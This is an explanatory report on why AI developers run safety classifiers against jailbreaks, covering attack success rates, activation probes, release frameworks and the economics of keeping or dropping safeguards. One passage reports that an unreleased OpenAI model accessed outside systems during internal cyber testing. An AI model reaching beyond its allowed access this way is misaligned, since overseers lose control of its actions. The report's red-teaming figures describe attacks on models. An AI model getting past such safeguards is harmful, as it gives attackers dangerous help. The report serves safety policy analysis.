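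Sharma and colleagues compared safety training with classifiers on a random sample of prompts from their prize programme. About 16 per cent of the attacks succeeded against a model without safety training, and about 14 per cent succeeded against one with it. Adding an input classifier to the trained model lowered the rate to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5 per cent. Together, the classifiers stopped about 96 per cent of the attacks that would have beaten safety training alone. Most attacks failed even against the model without safety training, probably because many attackers had changed the question so much that the answer was no longer harmful.

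The activation probe complicates this argument because it depends on the main model's internal activations. Anthropic argues that an attacker can trick a model into giving a harmful answer more easily than they can control those activations. The probe also tends to make different mistakes from a separate classifier, so it can catch harmful content the classifier misses, even though it shares most of its computation with the model it guards.

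Steering can also use a scoring model separate from the main model, as ARGS and controlled decoding do, so independence is not in itself a reason to prefer stopping. But steering needs the main model to offer a safe alternative, and a thoroughly fooled model may offer very few. In the SafeSpec experiment, choosing from 20 alternatives without the inserted sentence still let 44 per cent of attacks through, while stopping let through 1 per cent. A classifier can stop an answer no matter what the model would have written instead. This may be the best reason, apart from cost, to prefer classifiers for the most dangerous subjects, but it is an inference, and no developer is known to have given this reason.

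### Anthropic's proposal to use classifier scores in sampling

Anthropic's plans suggest that the division between classifiers and decoding methods may not last. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that future work could make the system more robust by feeding classifier signals into sampling, or by training models to resist requests to disguise their answers. Anthropic calls both ideas promising in its article for general readers.

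The company has not published a design. The obvious design, using the activation probe to steer every token, would lose much of the probe's compute savings because the probe can score a token only after the main model has processed it. Comparing ten candidates for the next token would require the main model to process all ten, though it could do so in parallel. A developer could avoid this by training a different component to predict a score for every possible next token from the model's current internal values.

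The server could also let the model write normally and intervene only when the probe's score rises, as SafeSpec does. It would then go back to an earlier point and generate a different continuation instead of ending the answer. On the roughly 95 per cent of exchanges that Anthropic's probe does not escalate, this would add almost no computation and change no words. However, the server would have to hold back each passage until the probe had checked it.

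## What made developers willing to pay for classifiers?

At Anthropic, much of the pressure to pay for classifiers came from the company's own rules about when it may release a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted a *safety framework*, a public policy that calls for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. Such a framework changes what a manager must weigh against the cost of a classifier.

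In a hypothetical example, a model would bring in $100 million and cost $60 million to run. A classifier with an overhead of 23.7 per cent adds about $14 million to the running cost, reducing the profit from $40 million to $26 million. A manager who is free to leave the classifier out will see it as a loss of $14 million. But if the company is not allowed to release the model without a safeguard, the choice is between a profit of $26 million and no profit.

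The same reasoning would justify paying for SafeDecoding if it met the requirement. A framework can therefore explain why a developer paid for some safeguard, but it explains why the developer chose a classifier only if the framework's wording favours classifiers.

### What the frameworks require before release

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed the protections of a higher *AI Safety Level* (ASL). ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Early versions of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

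Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the deployment standard in force when the company released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". To do so, it had to meet seven criteria:

1. map the threats and the ways an attacker could misuse the system;
2. build several layers of defence, each designed to catch what the earlier ones miss;
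3. show by red teaming that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently;
4. find and fix jailbreaks promptly;
5. decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable, and check for it regularly;
6. set rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards;
7. explain how the model will meet these criteria when another company hosts it.

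The criteria don't mention classifiers. Their only technical example is a high detection rate from "harm refusal techniques", and the standard allows for new technologies. A decoding-time method could have served as one of the layers, but Anthropic would have had to show that the whole system could withstand determined attackers. Sharma and colleagues had collected that kind of evidence for classifiers, and they state in a footnote that the work was part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy.

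Anthropic chose classifiers before it published any figure for their overhead. Its online history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 with four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers on prompts and answers, slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks. Anthropic planned to use a streaming classifier to keep delays short. The plan also mentions "completion interventions" without explaining them. These might have included some form of steering, but their stated purpose was filtering.

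OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes a similar approach. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give them. OpenAI may not deploy a High model without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

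That requirement sets a level of protection but doesn't specify a method. It is also hard to apply. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the kinds of misuse safeguards OpenAI proposes but finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. A company with a standard this loose can choose the cheapest safeguard it is willing to defend as sufficient.

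Anthropic (2026) describes Google DeepMind's framework as broadly similar to its own. Google's activation probes guard against cyberattacks, a field OpenAI's framework also covers. But that overlap doesn't establish that Google built the probes to satisfy its own framework.

Anthropic's wording has since become more specific. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lists "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons. The details may change, but the protection must stay at least as strong. The policy's recommendations for the rest of the industry still do not specify a method. They call for restricting what a model does or detecting misuse quickly, together with a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably defeat these measures. Anthropic therefore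 named classifiers in its policy after it had a working system. A decoding method would now have to supplement the classifiers or be shown to work at least as well.

### How the policy worked inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on its policy and led the 2026 rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that researchers prioritized constitutional classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. He thinks such a policy can have this effect without being unbreakable. Staff work hard to meet a standard their company has publicly set because missing it would embarrass the company.

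Besides training the classifiers, Anthropic had to build them into its production systems, keep those systems fast and cheap, and change them whenever the classifiers changed. Staff had to deal with customers who complained about false refusals or wanted exemptions. Partners that host Claude had to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky says that this work involved people in many departments with their own managers and priorities, and that the policy gave them a common goal and an official responsible for coordinating them.

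A decoding-time method would need much of the same work as a classifier. Once a company has done that work for classifiers, it can reuse the connections, customer procedures and partner agreements for a better classifier. Steering would still require new engineering and new tests of answer quality. The method deployed first therefore has an advantage that isn't reflected in the number of operations each method needs, though Karnofsky does not make this comparison himself.

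Karnofsky helped to develop the idea of these policies in 2023, so he has some interest in crediting them. But he also admits he is "pretty uncertain" whether resisting these particular jailbreaks was worth the effort. Anthropic agrees with him about the cause, reporting that it developed its input and output classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard and that it met the standard at reasonable cost. The order of events also fits this account, since the policy came first, followed by the plan for classifiers, the research, and the release of Opus 4.

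It is less clear whether the policy strictly required classifiers on Opus 4, because Anthropic called them a precaution. But Anthropic also said the policy requires stronger protections if the company has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and under the policy that seems to have been enough to make them a condition of release.

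### How developers limit the spending

Developers do not apply their most expensive safeguards to every model. Anthropic put ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4 but not on Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less on the weapons tests. That saving was temporary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company also released Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 under ASL-3.

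Anthropic also limited the Opus 4 classifiers to one subject at first, biological weapons. They were not meant to block every isolated fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin, because Anthropic's advisers expected a would-be attacker to need help with a long process over many conversations. A narrow target reduces false refusals. It does little to reduce computation when a classifier still has to process every prompt and answer, but it can help in a cascade, because fewer requests go on to the larger model.

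Anthropic can exempt an organisation from certain classifier actions after checking that it is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. The company continues to monitor exempt customers and can turn the blocking back on. The exemption spares a biology laboratory, for example, from false refusals, but it may not save any computation if the classifiers keep running for monitoring.

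After a conversation, Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that the real-time ones missed. Like OpenAI's asynchronous checks, these classifiers do not delay the user. Anthropic can use the results to retrain the real-time classifiers.

Finally, a developer can relax its safeguards after a launch. OpenAI often gives Safety Reasoner strict policies at first and may loosen them later. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or change the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 did not need them. The high cost of safeguards at launch may therefore be temporary, which makes it easier to accept.

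### Do developers pay only when a release depends on it?

Anthropic's history, including its decision to guard Opus 4 but not Sonnet 4, could support the more cynical explanation that companies run classifiers only when they could not release a model without them. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy.

OpenAI's conduct doesn't fit this explanation. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner on images, on videos from Sora 2 and on text about self-harm, none of which is among the three areas in its Preparedness Framework. According to the framework, the company's safety measures also address many harms below its threshold for severe harm. OpenAI's researchers described a moderation classifier in 2022, the year before Anthropic published its policy. Claude models also had automated misuse detection before ASL-3, as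 part of Anthropic's lower tier of protections.

Companies have commercial reasons to run such filters, such as avoiding bad publicity and lawsuits and satisfying customers who do not want offensive output. That these reasons motivate them is an inference, but it would explain why simple filters are common even where no safety framework requires them. The frameworks better explain why a company would pay for classifiers that can withstand thousands of hours of attack by skilled people, in a field where almost no customer would notice the difference.

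The share of spending due to each cause is unclear. OpenAI's figure of up to 16 per cent of total compute, for example, does not separate biological weapons from self-harm or video.

A company that must add burdensome safeguards once a model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's risk assessment seemed to be under "distortive pressure" as the company prepared for ASL-4, whose requirements were much harder to meet than those of ASL-3. With Opus 4, however, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections while it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. The difference may be that the ASL-3 requirements were manageable. Anthropic described the classifiers' compute overhead as "moderate", whereas Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the expected ASL-4 requirements in time without pausing development or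 something close to it.

### When development itself depends on safeguards

A framework can also stop a model's development. OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", requires safeguards while a model is still in development, and under the 2025 framework OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

In August 2026, OpenAI came close to this situation with Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Astra results and an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

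eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI responded by tightening its models' permissions and network access. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework.

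Monitoring a model in training differs from checking customers' requests because there are no customers to annoy with false refusals, but a model that can use tools may do damage before anyone reads its output. If a training run takes 20 weeks, monitoring that uses an extra 5 per cent of the run's compute takes about as much chip time as a one-week pause would waste. A developer that expects monitoring to prevent a longer pause could accept an overhead that it would resist on ordinary chat traffic.

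### The temptation to remove classifiers

In early 2026, classifiers still accounted for close to 5 per cent of total inference costs in some of Anthropic's models, according to Amodei. He writes that they reduce the company's profit margins, but he thinks using them is the right thing to do.

Five per cent of the total is equivalent to an overhead of about 5.3 per cent (0.05/0.95). The 2025 system's 23.7 per cent overhead would have been about 19 per cent of the total. If the separate classifiers had that overhead, the two-stage cascade that replaced them would add about 6.6 per cent, or roughly 6 per cent of the total, close to Amodei's figure. He does not identify the models or classifier version, so the match may be a coincidence.

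Amodei acknowledges that some other companies have also put classifiers in place. But not every company has, and nothing requires those that have them to keep them. He worries about a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each company gains by dropping its safeguards although all of them would be better off if everyone kept them. The incentive can be written simply. Suppose a classifier costs $c$ a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by $\Delta p$, and the disaster would cause damage $H$. If the company would bear only a fraction $s$ of the damage, keeping the classifier pays for the company and for society under different conditions:

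$$\text{company: } s\,\Delta p\,H > c \qquad\qquad \text{society: } \Delta p\,H > c$$

Suppose a classifier costs $50 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents an average of $100 million in damage a year, twice its cost. But a company that would bear only a tenth of the damage avoids an average loss of just $10 million a year, so it would save money by removing the classifier.

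Economists call this gap between private and public benefit a *negative externality*, and so does Amodei. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each company's choice would also hurt the others, for example because a disaster involving one company's model led governments to restrict them all.

Companies are less tempted to drop classifiers that cost less to run. If the overhead fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the cost in the example would fall to $10 million and the company would break even. The activation probe may therefore make classifiers easier to keep in service as well as easier to introduce.

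OpenAI's framework covers the case where another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It plans to maintain ASL-3 protections, including the classifiers, whatever other companies do, but says it cannot commit to following all of the more ambitious recommendations alone.

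The law currently puts little direct pressure on developers to run classifiers. According to Anthropic, California, New York and the European Union have started to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI (2026) adds that some of its internal practices under the Preparedness Framework go beyond what the law requires. A public framework makes it easier for outsiders to notice if a company drops a safeguard, but this puts much less pressure on developers than the EU's rule on marking AI-generated text, which led OpenAI to release its watermark.

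Amodei wants transparency laws first and more specific rules once the risks are clearer. He thinks it may soon be time for targeted legislation on biological weapons. Such a law could remove the advantage of dropping classifiers, particularly if it applied to every developer.

### Why developers differ

Amodei does not name the companies that lack classifiers, and a company may run safeguards that it does not describe. Still, developers differ in how much they disclose. Anthropic names classifiers in its policy and has published their costs and the results of attacks on them. OpenAI and Google describe their methods, but OpenAI does not say how often Safety Reasoner runs, and Google does not say which Gemini models have probes. Meta has not named the classifiers that check answers in Meta AI.

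Part of the difference comes from how companies distribute their models. Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers or through partners that agree to use the same classifiers. A developer that lets people download a model's weights has no such control. According to Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, safeguards would probably be easy to remove by fine-tuning in that case, which could make the red-teaming requirement difficult or impossible to meet. Meta offers Llama Guard to people who run its open models, but they decide whether to use it and they pay for the computation. A decoding-time method would have the same problem, because whoever runs the model also controls decoding.
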